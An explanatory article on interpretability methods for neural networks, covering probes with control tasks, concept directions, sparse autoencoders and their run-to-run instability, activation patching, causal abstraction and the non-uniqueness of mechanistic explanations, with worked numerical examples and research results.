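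| Changes during learning | Some differences in connections that activity hides | Whether the connections or the learning rules differ |

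## Reading the activations of artificial neural networks

Neuroscientists often have to choose between these kinds of evidence because each is slow and expensive to collect, but researchers who study an artificial neural network can collect nearly all of them.

| | Brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Voxel averages, or a sample of neurons | The activation of every unit |
| Repeating an input | The response varies from trial to trial | The activations are the same, apart from rounding or deliberate randomness |
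| Connections | Complete maps for only a few small animals | Every weight |
| Learning | Cannot be rerun | Researchers can train the network again from a different starting point |

AI developers have compared inspecting a network's activations to scanning a brain. Inspecting activations gives more direct access, since researchers don't have to model a blood response and the measurements aren't averaged over neighbouring units. But interpreting the measurements is a similar problem, because a researcher who knows that unit 1,402 has an activation of 2.7 still has to work out what the network is computing.

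Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe the main obstacle to interpreting activations as polysemanticity, where a single unit responds to several unrelated concepts. This happens partly because networks represent more concepts than they have units.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of how little a perfect recording can reveal. This method computes with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A much simplified version adds a secret random digit to each number and keeps only the last digit of the result. If the secret digits are 8 and 5, the numbers 3 and 4 become 1 and 9. The machine adds these to get 10 and keeps the 0. Subtracting both secret digits from 0 gives −13, and adding 20 to get a single digit gives 7, the right answer. A researcher who recorded 1, 9 and 0 exactly would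 not know that the machine had added 3 and 4.

Existing schemes can do this for any calculation made of additions and multiplications. They are too slow for many uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical limits may push networks and brains towards simpler formats. So activations are probably easier to read than this in practice, but complete access to them doesn't guarantee that they are.

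### Probes and control tasks

A probe does for a network what a decoder does for a brain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model of the time. A linear probe works as follows:

1. Run sentences through the language model and store the list of activations, h, for each word.
2. Label each word with its part of speech, using a list of 45 tags.
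3. Adjust a matrix A and a vector b until Ah + b gives the highest score to the right tag as often as possible. The language model itself stays the same.
4. Test the probe on new sentences.

The linear probe tagged 97.2% of the words correctly. However, many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could score well by recognising each word and memorising its usual tag. To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang created a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. "Cat" might always count as a verb, for example, so grammar doesn't help a probe predict the tags. The researchers defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

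| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control task, so the hidden units mostly helped it to memorise.

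Considering selectivity can also change which layer of a network looks most informative. Accuracy was slightly higher for ELMo's first layer than for its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity may simply be easier to read from the first layer.

This also shows a weakness of the control task. Its labels depend only on the word, so activations that make words easy to recognise raise any probe's control score. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that got 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the control task. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which reflects both the probe's final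 accuracy and how hard that accuracy is to reach.

More recent studies design the control around the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on two large language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict whether activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model when researchers copy them into a run where it answers directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting only their position in the reasoning.

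The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes were more likely than their controls to rank a random success above a random failure, so they must have used information beyond the position. The probability was higher by 0.28 on average in LLaMA and 0.26 in Qwen.

In small networks with simpler tasks, the difference in accuracy between probes and control probes can be close to the maximum. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports probes that identified almost perfectly whether a network had received an odd or even number of ones, while control probes with labels from other sequences stayed at 50% accuracy.

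Good controls make it unlikely that the probe learned the task itself instead of reading information already in the activations, but they don't show that the network uses that information. For language models, Hu and colleagues base this warning on two 2021 studies, one by Ravichander and colleagues and one by Elazar and colleagues.

Suppose one hidden unit holds the value a, another holds b, and the output is 1 × a + 0 × b. A probe can read b perfectly, although b has no effect on the output. In a network this small, a researcher can see the zero by reading the weights, which a brain scan would not allow. In a large model, b would mix with other values over many layers, so reading the weights seldom shows whether b affects the output, and researchers have to change the activations instead.

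### Directions that stand for concepts

Researchers can also look for a concept by averaging a network's activations over inputs that contain the concept and subtracting the average over inputs that don't. The result is a direction in activation space, in which each unit is one axis. Reading and steering networks through such directions is often called representation engineering.

For example, a layer with two units might respond to four inputs like this:

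- with the concept: (1, 0) and (3, 2), which average (2, 1)
- without the concept: (0, 1) and (2, 3), which average (1, 2)
- direction: (2, 1) − (1, 2) = (1, −1)

An input's score along this direction is the activation of unit 1 minus that of unit 2. The score is 1 for both inputs that contain the concept and −1 for both that don't. Neither unit alone can separate the two groups. Unit 1, for example, is at 1 or 3 when the concept is present and at 0 or 2 when it isn't, so any threshold on it misclassifies at least one input.

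This is the main argument for treating populations as the useful level of description. Hu and colleagues give a parallel from the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still decode task variables after excluding the neurons individually selective for them. In artificial networks, a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor predictor of its importance for the task. But other experiments have found single units that have a clear meaning and affect behaviour, so Hu and colleagues recommend treating the level of description as a hypothesis to test.

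Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested directions of this kind in a small network that outputs two properties of its input. Adding or subtracting enough of one property's direction changed the network's output for that property on every input. The output for the other property stayed the same unless they added or subtracted an extremely large amount.

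That is strong evidence for the directions in this network, but its designers had made the two properties statistically independent, and properties in real text are often correlated. If the honest answers in a dataset also tend to be shorter, the difference between the averages will reflect both length and honesty, and the score alone can't separate them. Finding a direction also reveals little about how the network computed the concept.

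### Sparse autoencoders

To use a probe or a concept direction, researchers have to choose the concept in advance. With sparse autoencoders, they can search for concepts without choosing them first. Researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network, which tries to rebuild a list of activations x from a few active parts:

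- f = σ(W₁x + b₁)
- x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here f lists how strongly each feature is active, x̂ is the reconstruction, and σ sets most entries of f to zero. There are usually many more features than units. Each feature has a direction, given by its column of W₂, and the reconstruction is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

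The squared error measures how badly the reconstruction fits. S(f) is a penalty that grows with the activity in f, and λ sets the penalty's weight. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

A feature in this sense is a direction that helps to reconstruct activations from only a few directions at a time. Researchers name it by looking at the text that activates it most. The formula does not require the network itself to use that direction as a unit of its computation.

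In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) show how the formula can lead to the wrong parts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes independently. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one might learn nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. If both reconstruct the activations perfectly and the penalty is 0.1 for each active feature, the total penalty is 0.2 with six features and 0.1 with nine. Training would therefore select the combinations, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

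Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, an early language model. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from the first, which split those features into simpler parts. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they probably don't fully describe many of the features.

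Small autoencoders also miss information. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller autoencoder with 768 features. Adding such features to the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its reconstructions. A larger size therefore adds some new features and merges or splits others, so no size gives a definitive list of features.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

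Even with the size fixed, the features depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They paired the features of the two runs to maximize the overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by input weights and pairing by output direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45° or less).

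With 32,768 features on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two runs shared 42% of their features. With 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, they shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear explanations, including one for abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who had trained only one autoencoder would have had little reason to suspect that another run might not find this feature.

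Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still learn different features from one trained on more data. They compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). In one set of tests on the language model Gemma 2 2B, training on 5 million tokens brought reconstruction close to the reference's, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

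Ghosh and colleagues also proved that runs with less data will eventually find the same features as runs with more, provided that training succeeds and every best solution contains the same features. The second condition is again identifiability, and more data can't compensate if it doesn't hold.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied features that disappear from one training run to the next. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one run had a similar direction in the others. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The features that rarely reappeared mattered less for reconstruction and for GPT-2's predictions, and they more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words.

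However, the unstable features of one run together covered much the same part of activation space as those of another, even though the individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs often produce different axes for the same part of the space, much as researchers can mix the channels of an encoding model without changing its predictions.

They tested this explanation on artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe points in a plane about equally well, so the runs recovered the same plane but different directions within it.

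Something similar may occur with real concepts. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 features whose combined activity arranges the days of the week in a circle. The circle lies in a plane, and no single pair of axes for that plane is the correct one.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than the evidence from artificial data. The unstable features had an effective dimension about 60% that of the activation space. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical direction, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

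Longer training didn't remove the instability. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. A different design nearly did remove it, but at a cost:

| Type of autoencoder | Active features per input | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Standard, with a penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |

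The standard version may be the better choice for a researcher who needs features that other people can find again, even though its reconstructions are worse. But runs of one method can agree because the method is biased toward certain solutions, as happened with the recurrent networks that all learned the same solution. Agreement between runs is therefore weaker evidence about what the network uses.

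### Features in a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models' activations. Many methods for studying brains could use a similar test, but a brain's connections can't be randomized this way.

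Heap and colleagues scored the features with a common automated method. A language model reads examples of text that activate a feature and writes an explanation. It then uses the explanation to judge whether the words marked in other examples are the ones that activate the feature. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. When the researchers fed the trained network pure noise in place of words, the scores fell almost to chance.

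This can happen because a random network still turns different words into different activations, so a feature can respond to one particular word and have a short, accurate explanation. The random networks did lack abstraction, however. In later layers of the trained networks, features responded to an increasing variety of words, while in the random networks they mostly remained tied to one or a few.

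A high explanation score therefore shows that a feature is easy to describe, but not that the network learned it. Reproducibility is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis on a random version of GPT-2, explanation scores could still be high, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

### When simple features dominate

The methods so far can also miss a feature that the network certainly uses. In their 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network with 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, to answer two questions:

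- easy = A
- hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy answer copies one input. The hard answer is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are on, so no single input gives any clue to it. The remaining 27 inputs are irrelevant. The network learned both answers perfectly, and its final layer computes each in the same way, as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. The activations in that hidden layer nevertheless look very different for the two:

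| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new inputs | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the variance in the last hidden layer | Over 50% | About 5% |
| Accuracy if only the two largest principal components remain | 100% | Chance |

Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most, and researchers often plot the largest two to see what a network represents. Here the plot shows two clear clusters, one for each easy answer, but doesn't show the hard answer. The network gave the hard answer with above-chance accuracy only when Lampinen and colleagues kept at least four components.

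This is partly because the network learns the easy answer sooner. Training it on the hard answer first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A network can also compute a hard feature in more than one way. For example, it can work out whether exactly one of X and Y is on as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These produce different patterns in the activations, so the variance spreads over several patterns instead of one.

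The bias doesn't always favour the simplest feature. In one type of image network, shape accounted for more of the variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. This makes the bias harder to correct, because researchers can't assume that weak signals represent complex features. Giving every direction equal weight would not work either, since most directions in the small network are irrelevant to its answers.

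Variance was a poor guide to importance in this network. Flipping the hard answer took a smaller change to the activations than flipping the easy one, because the hard feature takes up less of the variance. But a sparse autoencoder minimises squared error, and in a network with these proportions, leaving out the hard feature would lose only about 5% of the variance. An autoencoder that explained 89% of the variance, like the TopK version above, could miss such a feature.

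These biases also distort comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues compared dissimilarity matrices and found that two networks trained on the same kind of hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. If brains have similar biases, a model could match brain data well by sharing only the simple features. The noise ceiling might not reveal the missing features, because researchers often estimate it from how well one person's data predict another's, and two people could compute the same complex feature using different patterns of activity.

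Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from as full a description of behaviour as possible. This works well for the small network, because anyone who knows that it gives two answers will notice that the main components account for only one. But a large language model can do so many things that nobody has a complete list to check against.

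## Testing proposed mechanisms in artificial networks by intervention

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information in its activations by changing the activations and letting the rest of the network run as usual.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. But zero may be a value the component never normally takes, and the network may then fail only because its state is so unusual. Activation patching reduces this problem by replacing the activation with the same component's activation on a different input. Hu and colleagues note that the results can still depend on how researchers alter the input and how they score the effect.

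### Swapping one variable

Suppose a network receives three numbers, a, b and c, and has to answer "yes" if a + b is greater than c. Two small networks always get this right:

- **adding network:** h₁ = a + b and h₂ = c, with the answer "yes" if h₁ − h₂ > 0
- **subtracting network:** h₁ = a and h₂ = b − c, with the answer "yes" if h₁ + h₂ > 0

Their answers alone can't distinguish them. A researcher who suspects that a network adds a and b, then compares the sum with c, could test this by patching:

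1. Run the network on 2, 3 and 4. The answer is "yes", because 5 > 4.
2. Run it on 2, 1 and 1, and save the activations. The answer is again "yes", because 3 > 1.
3. Work out what the algorithm would answer if the sum from the second run replaced the sum in the first. The answer is "no", because 3 is less than 4.
4. Make the matching replacement in the network and see whether it also answers "no".

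| Network | Unit patched | Result | Answer | Matches the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | h₁ | 3 − 4 = −1 | No | Yes |
| Subtracting | h₁ | 2 + (−1) = 1 | Yes | No |
| Subtracting | h₂ | 2 + 0 = 2 | Yes | No |

Only the adding network passes. Neither input normally produces a "no", so the network can't pass by copying the answer from the other run.

Causal abstraction turns this test into a general definition. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write it as:

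τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is a change to the network. The function ω translates that change into a change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation requires that changing the network and then translating its state give the same result as translating the state first and then changing the algorithm. In practice, researchers test many pairs of inputs and report the share on which the network and the algorithm agree, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) calls the interchange intervention accuracy. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone doesn't show where the network represents each variable. To show that, researchers also have to assign each variable its own part of the network, as when h₁ stands for the sum.

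Trained networks rarely represent a variable in a single unit. For example, h₁ might be 0.8(a + b) + 0.6c and h₂ might be 0.6(a + b) − 0.8c. Neither unit alone equals a + b, but 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ does. Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations. It leaves the network unchanged and adjusts a rotation of the activations until patching along a few of the new axes produces the algorithm's answers.

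Geiger, Icard and colleagues used this method on a network that classifies two pairs of objects as alike if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. They expected the network to compare the objects within each pair, then compare the two results. They couldn't match these steps to groups of units, but they found a match after rotating the activations.

### How many explanations can one network have?

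In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests like these single out one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could check almost every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They tried two search strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, they looked for a circuit (a subset of the units and connections) that computes XOR on its own, then tried to interpret each of its units as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. In the algorithm-first strategy, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of units whose activations could stand for its variables, and they required perfect agreement under patching.

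One circuit can have several interpretations. For example, a unit that adds two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four possible inputs. It computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if only activations above 1.5 do. Both interpretations describe the unit correctly, and nothing in the unit itself determines which threshold to use.

In the XOR network, 85 circuits worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. For the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, and found 159 perfect ways to map them onto the network. Both algorithms passed. The numbers grew quickly when they repeated the searches on networks of different sizes:

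| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| The XOR example | 45,543 interpretations | 159 mappings |
| Median with two units per hidden layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median with five units per hidden layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are underestimates because the searches in the lower two rows skipped the larger circuits.

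Some of these explanations could be true together, since a network could contain two working copies of an algorithm, and both locations would then be correct. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases on which an explanation could fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but with no clear further drop after four gates. A richer task may therefore rule out more explanations, but it doesn't seem to be enough to leave only one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed the test.

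### When the mapping does the work

Rotating the activations before patching gives a wrong algorithm more ways to pass. In the subtracting network, no mapping could recover the sum, because the inputs 2, 3, 4 and 2, 2, 3 produce the same activations (2 and −1) but have different sums. But suppose the network also has a unit h₃ = b, which has no effect on the answer. The researcher can now describe the activations with three new variables:

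- sum = h₁ + h₃
- third number = h₃ − h₂
- h₃ itself

To change the sum from 5 to 3 while keeping the other two fixed, the researcher must set h₁ to 0. The network then computes 0 + (−1) = −1 and answers "no", as the algorithm requires. This works for every pair of inputs because h₁ + h₂ always equals the sum minus the third number, so the subtracting network now passes perfectly, although it never computes a + b and ignores h₃.

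Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that performs the task, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
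- Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, if every input produces different activations, a complex enough mapping can identify the input from them, compute what the algorithm would do and set the activations to values that produce the same output. The mapping then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

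Sutter and colleagues showed that a mapping of this kind can also be learned. They tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names, then uses it to choose one. With flexible nonlinear mappings, the algorithm agreed perfectly with models whose weights were still random, which can't do the task. It also aligned with two small trained models that had failed to learn the task. When the mapping was a rotation, agreement was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

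The flexible mappings sometimes failed. On the task with two pairs of objects, agreement stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that begins by copying the first object, probably because the mapping was too simple. The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that researchers can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. They deny that this is always a good explanation, because an explanation should also help predict what the system will do in new situations. For example, a child who really compares the relations between two pairs of objects, and can already tell up from down, should manage the task with arrows as well as with shapes and faces.

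This requirement would catch the false account of the subtracting network if, for example, h₃ stopped rising once b passed 10. The network would still answer correctly, because it ignores h₃, but the mapping would underestimate the sum for larger values of b, so patching would give wrong answers. The new inputs have to differ in kind from the old ones, because the random networks still passed when Sutter and colleagues measured agreement on examples they hadn't used to fit the mapping.

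Another response is to allow only linear mappings, but the mapping in the h₃ example was already linear. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that the same problem occurs in real language models. A parasite feature combines two unrelated directions in the activations, one that separates two kinds of input and one that changes the output. They trained a linear mapping for a Pythia model on a rule that English doesn't have, in which "man" takes "is" and "woman" takes "are". Patching the subject's gender through this mapping changed which verb the model preferred.

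In their other example, Sutter and colleagues found a linear mapping that seemed to locate where Llama 3.1 8B carries a one during addition, but the model can add almost as well without this supposed carry. A person adding 27 and 64 carries a one from the units to the tens, and a language model might do the same. If so, patching in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such patches often worked, which could easily mislead a researcher. But the direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the tens digit. When the researchers removed both directions, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after removing random directions.

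### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers disagree about whether two networks that produce the same outputs on modular addition use the same algorithm. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 10 + 4 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition with 59 numbers. Many of the networks represented each number as a point on a circle, with the number a at angle wa, where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. Zhong and colleagues described two ways to compute the answer from these points.

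The clock algorithm adds the two angles. This requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, since cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)). The pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two points. For a given answer, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it is in. Each algorithm gives every possible answer c a score, and the network picks the highest:

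- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are normally highest for the correct answer. But the pizza score has an extra factor that depends on how far apart a and b are, because the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the points move apart. The table gives the score of the correct answer on a 12-hour clock, where w is 30°.

| Sum | Distance between the numbers | Clock score | Pizza score |
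|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the midpoint is at the centre of the circle, so it can't be used to determine the answer. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite each other, and a network can also use several circles with different spacings, so that when the midpoint on one circle is too close to the centre to be useful, it can use another.

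Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to distinguish the algorithms. They measured "distance irrelevance", which compares how much the correct answer's score varies among input pairs the same distance apart with how much it varies overall. It should be low for the pizza algorithm. It was 0.17 in a network with constant attention, which gives both inputs equal weight, and 0.85 in one with ordinary attention. They also compared the output's sensitivity to small changes in each input. These two sensitivities should generally differ under the clock algorithm. Their average similarity was 0.99 in the supposed pizza network and 0.33 in the supposed clock network.

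They then removed all but one of the circles. The supposed pizza network failed completely at certain distances between a and b, while the accuracy of the supposed clock network didn't depend on distance. With one circle left in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula explained 75%. That 75% could seem like good evidence for the clock formula to someone who hadn't considered the pizza algorithm. The two algorithms don't cover every solution, since only about a third of the single-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

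In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the two networks use different algorithms. They grouped first-layer units that respond at the same frequency and analysed each group as a whole. In the same two trained networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in a group's inputs, and the points formed a disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm, rather than the circle expected from the clock algorithm. Across 703 networks of each design, the pairs of numbers that activated units most were nearly the same with constant attention as with ordinary attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

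*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly describes both networks as using an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

The new evidence is strong for the first layer, where the network supposed to use the clock algorithm looks like one that uses the pizza algorithm. The large difference that Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs remains, and it may come from how later steps use the disc. The networks could therefore share an algorithm at an abstract level but differ in the details, and whether they have "the same mechanism" depends on which of Marr's levels is meant. An experimenter could test the later steps by moving a point on the disc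 towards the centre without changing its direction. If the network uses the pizza algorithm, the correct answer's score should fall.

### Do two networks share a mechanism?

Researchers could settle such disputes more easily if they first tested their methods on networks with a known algorithm. *CAuSE* (2025) describes one way to make such a network, interchange intervention training, which trains the network to match a chosen algorithm under patching as well as in its normal outputs. Another is to write the algorithm as a program and convert it directly into a network's weights.

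Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, converted six programs into neural networks. Each program checks whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and inspect the result, and two count to detect duplicates. Sun and Toneva generated 100 networks for each program, with different designs and weights but the same algorithm. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

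They used these networks to test a method for finding out whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. The method assumes that if two networks work in the same way, variants of one should look no more like each other than like variants of the other. To compare networks A and B:

1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task.
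2. Check whether a variant of A has activations closer to another variant of A than to a variant of B. Count 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Do the same starting from a variant of B.
4. Repeat this n times and add up the counts to get s.

The score, called congruity, is 1 − |s/n − 1|. If the networks are equivalent, a variant should be closer to its own group in about half the comparisons, so s/n and the congruity are both about 1. If a variant is always closer to its own group, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0.

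Among the networks with known algorithms, congruity was high when two networks came from the same program. It averaged an intermediate 0.43 among the sorting programs, which share a strategy but differ in detail, and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The method therefore clearly distinguished sorting from counting.

Sun and Toneva also applied it to language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in two GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of several sizes. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. If this holds more generally, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a large one.

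The method requires knowing which parts of a network can change without affecting its mechanism, although it doesn't require an interpretation. For the language models, that information came from circuits found in earlier studies. Méloux and colleagues showed that many circuits can pass the usual tests, so choosing the wrong circuit could produce variants that don't share the original mechanism. A high score also doesn't identify the shared algorithm, which someone still has to work out for at least one of the networks.

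### Why an effect does not reveal a role

Even when an intervention changes the output, it may not show what the component does. Suppose one unit outputs 4 for every input, and later units need this constant to work. Setting the unit to zero would ruin the network's answers, so a researcher might conclude that the unit computes something important about the input. Patching in the unit's activation from another input would correct this mistake, because that activation is also 4 and the output would stay the same. Hu and colleagues draw a parallel with the songbirds, where silencing one area disrupted the song by disturbing another.

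A component can contribute substantially to a network's output even if removing it has little effect. When researchers remove attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, later components can partly compensate. The amount of this self-repair varies from input to input.

For example, suppose a main component adds 6 to the score of the right answer, and a backup adds half of whatever the main component leaves short of 10:

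- normal operation: 6 + (10 − 6)/2 = 8
- main component removed: 0 + (10 − 0)/2 = 5
- main component removed, backup held at its usual value: 0 + 2 = 2

Removing the main component lowers the score by only 3, although it normally contributes 6. With the backup held fixed, removing it lowers the score by the full 6. The small loss of accuracy in the carry experiment is strong evidence that the model can do without those directions, but because of self-repair, it doesn't prove that the model never used them, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

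Hu and colleagues propose five principles for inferring mechanisms. One is to start from a specific claim about what a component does, then predict where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change and which should stay the same. They add a preliminary principle that every inference depends on the measurement, so researchers should check whether another reasonable way of measuring or intervening gives the same result. The table turns the five principles into questions and applies them to the example of adding and comparing.

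| Principle | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Treat the object of explanation as a hypothesis | Is the computation organised in single units, directions, circuits or something else? | Is the sum in h₁ alone or spread over both units? |
| 2. Separate information that is present from information that is used | Does changing the information change later steps or the output? | The unit h₃ stores b, but removing it changes no answer. |
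| 3. Separate having an effect from having a role | Which operation does the component perform, and what would a different role predict? | If h₁ holds the sum, patching it should act like changing a + b with c fixed. |
| 4. Work out how the roles fit together | Which components depend on which? | Does the network add before it compares, or subtract first? |
| 5. Look for what stays the same | Does the explanation hold for other inputs, tasks and training runs? | Does a retrained network also add first? |

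Hu and colleagues warn against treating the principles as a fixed checklist, because a later answer can change an earlier one. If retraining moves the sum to different units but the network still adds before it compares, it is better to explain the algorithm than the units. They cite language models in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent over training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed.

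### One true mechanism or any useful one

Researchers disagree about whether it matters that several explanations pass the same tests. Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to understand a network's mechanism completely, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims for practical improvements in safety. On the pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control what the network does, so a rival explanation that does this equally well is not a serious problem.

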